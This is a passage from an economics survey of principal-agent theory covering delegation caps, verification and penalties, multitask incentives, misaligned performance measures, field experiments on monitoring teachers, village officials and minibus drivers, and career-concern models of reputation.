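By their formula, the best list is 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03 for a bias of 0.3, and 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1 for a bias of 0.4. The more biased manager's list has higher values but is no smaller, and his decisions vary slightly more. A weaker version of the ally principle still holds, in that the chief executive would rather appoint the less biased manager.

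In a standard model with a constant bias, the principal should also give more discretion to an agent who has better alternatives to working for her (Augias and Uhe, 2025, *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*).

### What the outcome adds to the decision

Suppose that the division's results eventually show exactly how far the investment was from the best amount, and that the chief executive can punish the manager for any error. The manager gives up 0.04 by investing the best amount instead of his favourite. Any penalty he minds more than this will make him invest the best amount, which reduces her loss to zero. She never has to carry out the penalty, and she doesn't need to see the investment.

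A weak penalty can't achieve this. If the manager minds the penalty only as much as a loss of 0.01, he would rather overinvest by 0.2 and accept it than invest the best amount. But the chief executive can use it to enforce a more lenient rule that he invest no more than 0.1 above the best amount. Breaking this rule would gain him at most $0.1^2 = 0.01$, which is no more than he would lose from the penalty. In general, a penalty that he minds as much as a loss of $P$ can limit his overinvestment to $b-\sqrt{P}$.

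He now behaves like a manager whose bias is 0.1, so she can raise the cap from 0.8 to 0.9, and her loss is 0.0087. Occasional checks have the same effect. If she has a one in four chance of learning the state later and the penalty is 0.04, the expected penalty is again 0.01. She should therefore give him more discretion when she may be able to verify the state later, for the same reason that she should give more to a manager whose preferences are closer to hers.

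Noise makes penalties less effective. Suppose the results show how much the manager overinvested, but with an error of up to 0.5 in either direction, all errors being equally likely. The chief executive can punish only readings above 0.5, which he could never produce by investing the best amount. If he overinvests by $\delta$, the chance of such a reading is also $\delta$. He therefore chooses $\delta$ to minimize

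$$(b-\delta)^2 + P\delta$$

which gives $\delta = b - P/2$. To stop him from overinvesting at all, the penalty has to be worth 0.4, ten times as much as without noise. If it is worth only 0.04, he overinvests by 0.18. Her loss is then 0.0324 if she relies on the penalty alone, which is worse than using the cap and ignoring the results. With both the penalty and a cap of 0.82, it is 0.0246.

If the errors had no upper limit, the principal would sometimes punish a manager who had invested exactly the right amount. So a principal who sees only noisy outcomes and can't punish harshly has to rely mostly on limiting the manager's decision.

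### Checking a request before granting it

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, study a principal who can pay to learn everything the agent knows before she makes a yes-or-no decision. The agent always wants the same answer, as a loan applicant always wants the loan. The principal also has some evidence of her own, such as the applicant's credit record.

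The principal's best rule is a cutoff. If her evidence is favourable enough, she says yes without checking. Otherwise she says no unless the agent appeals, and she checks every appeal. An agent with a bad case gains nothing by appealing, so only agents with good cases appeal. The principal also loses nothing by letting the agent see her evidence.

The chief executive could use a similar procedure. Suppose each check adds 0.01 to her loss. She sets a default investment of 0.1, and the manager can request more if the best amount is at least 0.2. She checks every request and, if it is justified, invests the best amount. Her average loss, including the checks, is 0.0087, compared with 0.0293 under the cap.

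If a check costs $k$, her loss under the best version of this procedure is $k - \tfrac43 k^{3/2}$. This equals her loss under the cap when $k = b^2 = 0.04$, so she should use the cap if a check costs more than that. Under the procedure, the manager can get investments above 0.8, but he has almost no freedom. She therefore uses cheap checks before a decision in place of discretion, but can grant more discretion when checks come later and are backed by penalties.

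### Advisers and decision makers

Letting the agent see the principal's evidence can be harmful. In *Giving Advice Versus Making Decisions*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) consider a principal who lets the agent decide part of a policy and decides the rest herself. She sees his decision before making her own, so it also serves as advice. They use "transparency" to mean that the agent can see the principal's information, not that she can see his.

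The state is again uniform between 0 and 1. The principal and the agent each receive one piece of evidence, which is high with probability equal to the state and low otherwise. The agent's preferred policy is higher than the principal's by a fixed amount.

Suppose first that the agent can only advise. If he has low evidence but reports high, he raises the principal's decision by 1/4. If the gap is less than 1/8, this lie would put her decision further above his ideal than an honest report would leave it below, so he tells the truth, whether or not he knows her evidence.

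With a wider gap, he would lie. The principal can prevent this by giving him some authority, because he then has to make a decision consistent with the lie, which his evidence doesn't support. If he doesn't know her evidence, the lie moves his decision by 1/3. If he does know it, his own evidence counts for less, and the lie moves his decision by only 1/4. His loss per unit of authority is the square of this distance, so it is 1/9 in the first case and 1/16 in the second. The principal therefore has to give more authority to an agent who knows her evidence.

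The formulas in the online appendix to *Giving Advice vs. Making Decisions* show how much more authority she has to give him when he can see her evidence. With a gap of 0.15, she has to give him authority over 10% of the policy if he can't see it and 17% if he can. With a gap of 0.2, she has to give him 25% if he can't see it. If he can, she would lose more by keeping him honest than she would gain, so she gives him no authority and does without his information.

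Transparency also lets the agent use both pieces of evidence in the part of the policy that he controls. But this benefit outweighs the loss from the extra authority only when the gap is between 1/8 and 1/7.

These results run against the ally principle. An agent whose aims are close to the principal's gets no authority, because he gives honest advice without it. As the gap between their aims widens, she delegates more, until delegation drops to nothing at a gap of about 0.2.

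### When the principal doesn't know the odds

The cap of 0.8 is best because all states are equally likely. But a chief executive whose company is entering a new market may have no idea how likely different conditions are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the range of possible states and the agent's bias but not the odds. She looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst state.

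By this standard, the cap no longer helps. Under any fixed delegation set that leaves the manager a real choice, he overinvests by at least his full bias in some state, so her worst loss is at least $b^2$. Full discretion gives her a worst loss of $b^2$, and the cap of 0.8 does no better. If she decides alone and fixes the investment at 0.5, her worst loss is 1/4. So no fixed rule beats full discretion when the bias is at most 0.5, or deciding alone when it is larger.

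She can do better by choosing the delegation set at random. For a bias of 0.5, He and colleagues describe a lottery that fixes the investment at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the manager choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed investment protects her when the state is low, while the range does so when the state is high. The lottery lowers her worst average loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

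The best lottery always includes a low default investment,

$$a_0 = b\left(1-\tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/b}\right)$$

and never permits anything between $a_0$ and $2b-a_0$. Above this gap, it sometimes offers a range with a random floor and ceiling. For a bias of 0.5, the default is 0.408 and the gap extends to 0.592. In the lowest state, the manager wants to invest 0.5, which is equally far from both, so he is willing to take the default. If she permitted anything in between, he would choose that instead. Her worst loss is $a_0^2$, or 0.166.

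He and colleagues show that she could run the lottery in stages. She announces the smallest expansion she will consider, and the manager either keeps the default budget or applies for more. If he applies, a random draw decides whether he succeeds, and if he does, he chooses an amount within a set range. They compare this to companies that make projects pass a series of reviews before committing large sums. Those reviews are also a hurdle, but companies decide them on the project's merits, not by lottery.

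The lottery helps much less when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.2, it reduces the worst loss only from 0.04 to 0.0393. It can also do worse than the cap on average. If all states are equally likely, the principal's average loss is 0.0379 with the lottery and 0.0293 with the cap. Even rough knowledge of the odds can change the best rule. In work cited by He and colleagues, the principal knows only the average state, and unbroken ranges, sometimes with random limits, are best again.

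## What happens when only part of the agent's work can be measured?

The repairman supplied one kind of effort and the division manager made one choice, but most jobs combine several kinds of work, and the principal can often measure only some of them. A school can test pupils' arithmetic, for example, but it has no good test of their curiosity.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as creative thinking and writing. The opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

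### How a bonus draws effort away

Let $e_1$ be the effort a teacher puts into basic skills and $e_2$ his effort on higher-order thinking. The two together cost him $C(e_1,e_2)$ and are worth $B(e_1,e_2)$ to the school. The test score is $e_1$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and nothing measures $e_2$. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each point of the score. The salary only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best bonus rate is the one that maximizes their total surplus,

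$$B(e_1,e_2) - C(e_1,e_2) - \tfrac12 r\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

where $r$ measures how much the teacher dislikes risk.

The bonus here rises in a straight line with the score. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in an earlier paper that, under certain assumptions, such a rule is the best possible when the agent works continuously over a period and can see his running total. Holmström illustrates the reason with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once he has reached it, or can no longer reach it, he gains by holding sales back for the next month. If every sale earns the same commission, he has no reason to delay sales.

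The teacher works on basic skills until the marginal cost of his effort reaches $\alpha$. He works on higher-order thinking only as long as he enjoys it, since nobody pays him for it. Most single-task models leave out the work an agent would do without a bonus because it doesn't affect the best contract. It matters here because a bonus for another task can reduce it.

The best bonus rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

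where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more of each effort. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ show how quickly each effort becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. $C_{12}$ shows how much an extra unit of one effort adds to the cost of the other, and it is positive when the tasks compete for his time. For each unit that $e_1$ rises, $e_2$ falls by $C_{12}/C_{22}$. The numerator is therefore the value of better basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills that pupils lose.

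For example, suppose the school values each unit of either effort at 1, the test has no noise, and the teacher's cost is

$$C = \tfrac12 e_1^2 + \tfrac12 e_2^2 + \tfrac12 e_1e_2 - (e_1+e_2)$$

The last term is the pleasure he takes in teaching. A bonus then changes his effort as follows.

| Bonus rate | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
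| 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The best bonus rate would be 1 if the tasks didn't compete. Because they do, a rate of 1 is no better than no bonus, and the best rate is 1/2.

If the school values thinking skills at 2 instead of 1, the best rate is zero, although the test measures effort on basic skills perfectly. If it values them more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, which would penalize good scores. But a teacher can usually lower his pupils' scores without any effort, so the school can't do better than a fixed salary. A measure that carries information about effort, and would therefore be valuable in a model with one task, can still be left out of the best contract here.

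If work on one task instead makes the other easier, the $\tfrac12 e_1e_2$ term is negative and the best bonus rises to 1.5, because teaching basic skills then also leads the teacher to do more on thinking skills.

### When any bonus is too much

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he neglects these entirely. He is willing to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't care how he divides them.

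The contractor doesn't care which task he works on, so if the principal pays even a tiny bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on that and neglects the rest. If she pays a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his hours as she asks. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if he doesn't mind risk. The teacher in the earlier example finds each task more tiring the longer it goes on, so a small bonus for one task takes only a little effort away from the other.

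Contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. This could be because commercial buyers can specify quality standards and check them, so they can reward speed without losing quality. Another possible explanation, mentioned by Holmstrom and Milgrom, is that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify a deadline.

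A poor measure of quality also limits the reward for quantity. Holmström describes a seller whose sales the firm can count exactly, but whose effect on its reputation it can judge only from customer feedback, which unhappy customers are more likely to give. If the seller cares only about his total hours, the firm has to pay the same rate for both tasks, or he will drop the one that pays less. Suppose total attention $T$ costs him $T^2/2$ and is worth $T$ to the firm if he divides it evenly. If the firm could measure both tasks exactly, the best rate would be 1. If the feedback has variance $\sigma^2$, the best rate for both is $1/(1+r\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is his risk aversion. With $r\sigma^2 = 3$, the commission on sales falls to 1/4, even though the firm measures sales exactly.

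### Changing the job instead of the pay

The principal can also encourage unmeasured work by restricting what else the agent may do. An employer might forbid private business during office hours, which limits the agent's decisions, as the rules in the previous section do. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, such limits matter most when the employer can't measure the work she wants. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to sell, so his employer can let him run more personal errands than she could let an official on a fixed salary run.

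The principal can also split the job, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. She can then offer the first worker a strong incentive without drawing effort away from the other tasks. This wouldn't work for a teacher whose lessons in basic skills and in thinking can't be separated.

The principal can also let the agent own what she can't measure. A restaurant manager who is paid for this year's sales may neglect the restaurant's reputation and equipment, which affect its value in later years. A franchisee bears that loss himself. At the time of the paper, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

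Evidence from the electronic components industry also fits the theory. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied why some firms employed their own sales force and others used independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a firm had changed its pay.

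### A measure that rewards the wrong work

A measure can also go up when the agent does something the principal doesn't want. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on a measure that differs from the principal's objective generally can't give the agent the right incentives, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

Suppose the principal values only $e_1$, but her measure is $e_1+e_2$, and each effort costs the agent half its square. If she pays $\alpha$ for each unit of the measure, he supplies $\alpha$ of each effort. The total surplus is

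$$\alpha - \tfrac12\alpha^2 - \tfrac12\alpha^2 = \alpha - \alpha^2$$

The best rate is 1/2, which gives a surplus of 1/4. If she could tell the two efforts apart, she would pay 1 per unit of $e_1$ and nothing for $e_2$, and the surplus would be 1/2. If she pays 1 per unit of the combined measure, the agent supplies the right amount of $e_1$ but puts as much effort into $e_2$, which reduces the surplus to zero.

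More generally, let the measure be $e_1 + g\,e_2$. The best rate is then $1/(1+g^2)$.

| Weight of the useless effort, $g$ | Best rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

If the principal ignores a measure's misalignment, she does little harm when it is slight, but when it is severe, she and the agent can be worse off in total than if the agent had done nothing.

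This example has no noise, and the agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter. In the earlier tenant farmer example, the landlord could solve the incentive problem by charging a fixed rent and letting the tenant keep the crop. That isn't possible here, because the agent can keep only what the parties can measure, and they can't measure what $e_1$ is worth. The problem also arises when the agent has only one task but does it in varying circumstances. He then works hard when his effort greatly affects the measure, which may not be when it greatly affects the outcome.

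Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers. As the bank raised its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts raised the managers' figures but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. He also mentions Atlanta's public schools, where investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools. Teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

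These cases show that agents sometimes manipulate a measure, but they don't show how often a measure does more harm than good. Field experiments are a better guide because researchers can compare agents the principal observes with similar agents she doesn't, and check work that doesn't affect the agents' pay.

### When attendance pay didn't reduce teaching

Seva Mandir, a non-profit, runs single-teacher schools in villages in Rajasthan, India. When the teacher is absent, the school is closed. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, tested whether monitoring and attendance pay would make teachers come more often.

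Seva Mandir gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to 57 randomly selected schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day was valid if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten valid days and 50 rupees for each further valid day. Teachers in the 56 comparison schools received a fixed 1,000 rupees a month, about $23 at the time, and were reminded that they were supposed to attend.

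Duflo and colleagues measured attendance separately by visiting every school unannounced once a month. Over 30 months, teachers were absent on 21% of visits to schools with cameras and 42% of visits to comparison schools. Few teachers seem to have cheated. In 54 of the 1,337 cases with both photographs and a visit on the same day, the teacher had valid photographs but was absent in the middle of the day.

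Attendance is only one part of a teacher's effort. The cameras didn't record how well a teacher taught, and pay didn't depend on what the children learned, so a teacher could have come to school for the money and done less once there. But when the schools were open, visitors found no significant difference between the two groups in how often the teacher was in the room, was speaking to the pupils or had written on the board. These are crude measures of teaching, but after a year, test scores in the schools with cameras were 0.17 standard deviations higher, and the children there had received about 30% more days of instruction.

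Duflo and colleagues think that teaching required little extra effort from the teachers once they were at school. The 15 teachers interviewed followed an established routine and spent little time preparing, which supports this view. In the multitask model, attendance and teaching hardly competed, so $C_{12}$ was small or even negative. A bonus for test scores might work differently. Duflo and colleagues cite one such programme in which teachers shifted effort towards the measured task and two others with very positive results.

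The experiment changed both observation and pay. Seva Mandir had no schools that combined cameras with a fixed salary, so the researchers used the timing of attendance to separate out the effect of money. A teacher who has come on only five of the first twenty days can't earn anything extra that month, although the camera still records him. On the first day of the next month, he can start earning towards the bonus again. Attendance jumped at the start of the month among teachers who had been too far behind to earn the bonus, but not among those who had already been earning it. The researchers also fitted a model of the teachers' decisions and set the financial incentive to zero. The model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which suggests that the daily record had little effect of its own. However, no teacher lost his job during the study, and the record might have mattered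 more if dismissal had been a real risk.

### What auditors don't check

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would definitely come. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road and read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

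Olken measured corruption independently by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. He sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the roads contained, and his team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages without the promised audit, and 19.2% in villages with it. Missing spending fell as much in villages that auditors visited only after construction as in villages they also visited during construction, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

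The audits didn't check who got the jobs. When projects were audited, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Overall, 30% of households had someone working on it for pay. Officials may have given work to their families to make up for some of the money they could no longer steal. They may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, which would have helped the officials pass the audit. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

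The quality of the work didn't suffer. Aspects that cost little, such as the road's compactness and the size and shape of the rocks, stayed the same. This is also evidence that the audits reduced theft rather than making the builders more competent, since more competent builders would have improved these aspects too.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most of these were procedural. In 17% of villages, for example, receipts were insufficient. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, so officials had little reason to fear prosecution. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years.

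### Watching the driver instead of the takings

A principal who sees only part of the agent's work can sometimes do better by observing more of it instead of weakening the agent's incentives. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) studies privately owned minibuses in Nairobi. The owner sets a daily revenue target, and the driver keeps whatever he earns above it. If he hands over too little, the owner may not hire him the next day. She doesn't know how many passengers he carried, and she pays for repairs.

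The arrangement gives the driver a strong reason to collect fares but little reason to look after the bus. He can drive off the road to avoid traffic, for instance, and leave the owner with the damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in factories, where workers paid per item may abuse shared machines.

An earlier version, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers installed tracking devices in 255 minibuses, each its owner's only bus, and gave half of the owners access to the data for six months. These owners could see where the bus was, how long and how far it had been driven, and how often the driver had broken safety rules. They could therefore observe his effort and his care for the bus, but they still could not see the fares. All the drivers knew about the devices, so the two groups differed only in what the owners could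 see.

When owners could see the data, drivers worked longer hours and drove off the road much less. Revenue stayed about the same, maintenance costs fell, and the owners' profits rose substantially. The owners kept the daily targets but lowered them slightly. Drivers did not improve one kind of effort at the expense of the other, since owners could now see both the hours and the careless driving.

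Using a model fitted to the data, Kelley and colleagues estimated that monitoring made the job worth $31 less to a driver, a drop of about 7%, while the owner gained about $41. Most of the owners' gain therefore came at the drivers' expense. The drivers lost mainly because they had to work harder and drive in a way they liked less, and the lower targets only partly compensated them.

Monitoring also made truck drivers in Liberia work harder, according to research by Golvine de Rochambeau that Kelley and colleagues cite. Her 2020 paper focuses on how drivers differ and on their intrinsic motivation, meaning their willingness to work well without a reward or a threat.

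### Can control reduce willing effort?

The homeowner's fixed wage works only because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom take this willingness as given. If control itself makes the agent less willing, he may put in less effort even when he has only one task.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent with 120 points decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent decided, the principal could require him to give up at least a small number or leave the choice entirely to him. A purely selfish agent would give up only what was required, so the requirement should only have helped the principal.

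When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave up about 23 on average if the principal left them free and 17.5 if she imposed the minimum. When it was 5, the averages were about 25 and 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced selfish agents to give up enough to offset what the others held back. Many of the agents who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have expected this reaction, since they left the agents free when the minimum was low.

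The requirement in this experiment limits the agent's decision but doesn't help the principal observe it. She could work out what he had given up from her own points with or without the requirement. The result is therefore stronger evidence about small delegation sets than about cameras or audits.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment, using the two lower minimums and 476 participants in total. Control again made some agents give less, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel out the benefits of control. In 2011, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that agents reacted less badly if the requirement wasn't aimed at one particular agent, or if it protected something that already belonged to the principal.

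The teachers in Rajasthan didn't seem to lose their motivation either. The attendance rule applied to every teacher with a camera, and most of their complaints were about details, such as losing a day's credit for being five minutes short. Duflo and colleagues quote one teacher who said his interest in running the school had grown with his pay. Others said their neighbours now asked them for fewer favours during school hours, because everyone knew that teachers would lose pay for a missed day.

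## Does an agent who works for his reputation work harder when he is seen more clearly?

The teachers in Rajasthan earned more for every extra valid day. Many agents have no such bonus but still work hard, because employers will later judge their ability by what they produce. Holmström modelled this in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which came out in 1982 and was published again in a journal in 1999.

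### Working to look talented

A manager works for two years. The outcome of his first year is his output,

$$y = \eta + e + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is his talent, $e$ his effort and $\varepsilon$ luck. Nobody knows his talent, including the manager himself. Employers know only that it averages $m$ and has variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. They see his output but can't write a contract on it, so his employer fixes his first-year wage before he starts. In the second year, employers compete for him and pay what they expect him to produce. He makes no effort in that last year, since nobody will judge him on it, so his second-year wage equals his expected talent.

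Employers don't see his first-year effort, but they can work out how much effort a manager in his position would make. They subtract this amount, $e^*$, from his output and treat the rest as a noisy measure of talent. If talent and luck are normally distributed, his second-year wage is

$$(1-w)\,m + w\,(y-e^*), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $w$ is the weight that employers put on output. One more unit of effort raises output by one unit and the later wage by $w$. If a unit of next year's pay is worth $\delta$ to him today, he works until the marginal cost of effort equals this gain:

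$$C'(e^*) = \delta w$$

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves the case with an effort cost of $e^2/2$ and no discounting, in which the agent's effort equals $w$. His effort is 1/2 if talent and luck have equal variances. If luck has four times the variance of talent, employers attribute most of a good year to luck, and his effort falls to 0.2. The efficient effort is 1, because each unit of effort produces one unit of output.

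When employers expect the manager to make an effort of 1/2, they subtract exactly that from his output, so his second-year wage averages $m$, just as it would if he couldn't influence it. But he would still lose by making no effort. His output would be 1/2 lower on average, and employers would mistake the shortfall for a lack of talent and pay him 1/4 less, while he would save only 1/8 in effort costs.

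The repairman's employer also knew how hard he had worked before she saw the running time, but she had chosen how strongly his pay would respond to that time. Here, how strongly pay responds to output depends on how much employers can learn from output, and no one chooses it.

### When employers already know him

A manager's effort is also only 0.2 if employers already know his talent four times as precisely as a year's output reveals it, where precision is one divided by the variance. If talent and luck have equal variances at the start of his career, employers reach this point after three years, because each year's output adds as much precision as they began with.

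In Holmström's version with many periods, young managers also have reason to work hard because their early output influences many later wages. Effort therefore falls over a career. If talent keeps changing, employers never finish learning about it, and effort settles at a positive level, which is close to the efficient one if the manager is patient. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects mathematical errors in this part of Holmström's paper but finds that the results are qualitatively unchanged.

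### Seeing effort, talent or luck

Suppose employers see the manager's effort as well as his output. To judge his talent, they now subtract his actual effort from his output, rather than the effort they expected. This leaves $\eta+\varepsilon$, which he can't influence, so he makes no effort. His first employer loses half a unit of output, and no one learns any more about his talent, because employers had already guessed his effort correctly.

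This result depends on effort having no lasting effect on the manager. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, point out that if he learns by doing, working hard raises his future talent, so employers will pay him for his effort even if they see it. If his first employer could also prove how hard he had worked, she could write a contract that paid him for effort.

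A noisy signal of effort has no effect on how hard the agent works. Suppose employers hear how often a supervisor found the manager at his desk. They are already sure how hard he worked, so they attribute an unusual figure to chance, and he gains nothing by trying to improve it. The same signal would be valuable under an enforceable contract. Dewatripont and colleagues show that information that matters under a contract can be irrelevant to an agent who cares only about his reputation.

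Employers might instead have a second signal of talent, such as a test score, or a signal of luck, such as the rest of the industry's results. The table compares these cases when talent, luck and the error in each extra signal of talent or luck all have a variance of 1.

| What employers see | Effort | Remaining variance of talent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output and a noisy signal of effort | 1/2 | 1/2 |
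| Output and effort itself | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output and a noisy signal of talent | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Output and a noisy signal of luck | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last two signals are equally useful for sorting but have opposite effects on discipline. A test score makes output less important to employers, which gives the manager less reason to raise output, whereas a record of his luck gives him more reason to raise it because output becomes a better guide to his talent. Under a contract, both signals would help the principal. The economist Jacques Crémer showed that knowing an agent's talent can also make it harder for the principal to threaten him with dismissal.

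In *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (2003), Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka tested in the laboratory whether revealing talent weakens effort. Firms competed for agents in two periods and saw the first period's profits before making their second offers. In one treatment, the firms also learned the agents' abilities. Agents in that treatment had no reputation left to build, so the theory predicted no effort, but they worked significantly harder than agents whose ability was hidden. The experiment differed from Holmström's model in that agents could also use effort to signal what they knew about their own ability. When agents know no more about their ability than firms do, hiding it does lead them to work harder.

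### Exact grades or pass and fail

Dewatripont and colleagues derived a condition that doesn't require normal distributions. With no discounting, the agent's effort satisfies

$$\operatorname{cov}\!\left(\eta,\ \frac{f_e}{f}\right) = C'(e^*)$$

where $f$ is the likelihood of what employers see and $f_e$ is the rate at which it changes with effort. The same ratio appears in Holmstrom's formula for the best contract. Reputation gives the agent a strong incentive when the results that effort makes more likely are also the results that talented agents tend to produce. In the corresponding condition for a contract, the agent's utility from pay takes the place of $\eta$, and the principal chooses the pay. An agent's talent isn't hers to choose, so she can influence his effort only by changing what employers see.

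The principal can sometimes increase the agent's effort by showing employers less. In an example from the same paper, a student's grade is his talent plus his effort. His talent is 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely, and he doesn't know which. His effort is 0 or 1, and an effort of 1 costs him 1/2. Employers pay him his expected talent.

If the school reports exact grades, the only ambiguous grade is 1, which could come from a student with talent 1 who didn't work or one with talent 0 who did. Every other grade reveals the student's talent. Effort therefore raises employers' estimate of his talent by 1 in only one case out of three. The average gain is 1/3, which isn't enough to make him work.

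Now suppose the school reports only whether he got at least 1. If employers expect him to work, they expect everyone to pass, so a pass earns him 2, the average talent. If he doesn't work, he fails one time in three and earns nothing, which reduces his average pay to 4/3. Working therefore raises his average pay by 2/3, which is more than it costs him. He would also work if employers expected him not to, because a pass would then earn him 3 and working would make it certain.

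The school gets more effort with pass-or-fail grades, but because everyone passes, employers learn nothing about talent, which exact grades would have revealed fully. The example also depends on an unusual distribution of talent, in which one type of student is far ahead of the others. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that exact grades produce more effort than pass-or-fail grades if talent and luck are independent and follow log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution.

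A measure can also discourage effort if working harder makes the measure look worse. In another of their examples, employers see only the condition of a worker's machine, which wears out with use. The worker enjoys working up to a point, but he works less than he would like so that employers will credit the machine's good condition to his skill. If the agent makes a decision rather than choosing how hard to work, the wish to look able may lead to conformism, where he chooses what an able agent would be expected to choose.

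### Teams: the quality of the work or who did it

A principal can reveal how good a team's contributions were without revealing who made them. Koch and Morgenstern (2005), in *From Team Spirit to Jealousy*, found that this can produce more effort than revealing only whether the project succeeded, and more than naming the contributors.

In the model, two colleagues each do one part of a project. Anyone can use a routine method, but only a talented worker who makes an effort can discover a better one, and he needs his colleague's cooperation to use it. Each knows his own talent but not the other's. To work through an example with the model's formulas, suppose half of all workers are talented, and a talented worker who makes an effort finds a better method half the time. The project always succeeds if both parts use better methods, half the time if one does, and a quarter of the time if neither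 does. Employers later pay each worker a wage equal to the probability that he is talented.

If employers see only whether the project succeeded, they believe a worker is 60% likely to be talented after a success and 44% likely after a failure. Trying raises a talented worker's chance of success by about 16 percentage points, so it raises his expected pay by only 0.026.

If employers see the two methods but not who used which, their estimate for each worker is 100% when both methods are new, 67% when one is, and 33% when neither is. Each new method raises both workers' pay by 1/3, so effort is worth 1/6. A worker who discovered nothing shares the credit for his colleague's discovery, which is a form of free riding but also makes him happy to cooperate.

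Naming the contributors would double the incentive if cooperation continued. Employers would know that a worker with a new method was talented, and would think a worker without one 33% likely to be talented. But a worker who found nothing can now gain by refusing to cooperate. If he lets his colleague succeed alone, employers put his chance of being talented at 33%. If he refuses, they see two routine methods and put it at 47%, because he may have had a good idea that his colleague blocked. A new method is then used only if both workers have found one.

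| What employers see | Gain from effort | Does a worker without a new method block his colleague? |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.026 | No |
| Both methods, without names | 0.167 | No |
| Both methods, with names | 0.067 | Yes |
| Both methods, with names, if blocking were impossible | 0.333 | No |

In this example, naming contributors still produces more effort than revealing only success or failure. The order reverses if success is a very reliable sign that someone used a new method.

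One step of the argument looks fragile because Koch and Morgenstern assume that a worker blocks his colleague when he is indifferent. If employers expected everyone to cooperate, a worker without a new method would gain nothing by blocking. They show that they don't need this assumption if cooperation sometimes breaks down for innocent reasons, since employers then have another reason to excuse him. Sharing the project's profits makes blocking more costly, but doesn't always prevent it when reputations are worth more than the profits.

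Blocking also makes reputations less useful for assigning people to jobs, because a talented worker whose colleague blocked him looks the same as a worker who found nothing. Employers who rely on reputations can therefore make worse assignments when contributors are named than when they are anonymous.

Koch and Morgenstern offer this as a reason economists usually list coauthors alphabetically, as they did in about 85% of joint papers at the time. The custom fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it, because coauthors might also choose alphabetical order to avoid arguing about who contributed more.

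### Rating several agents

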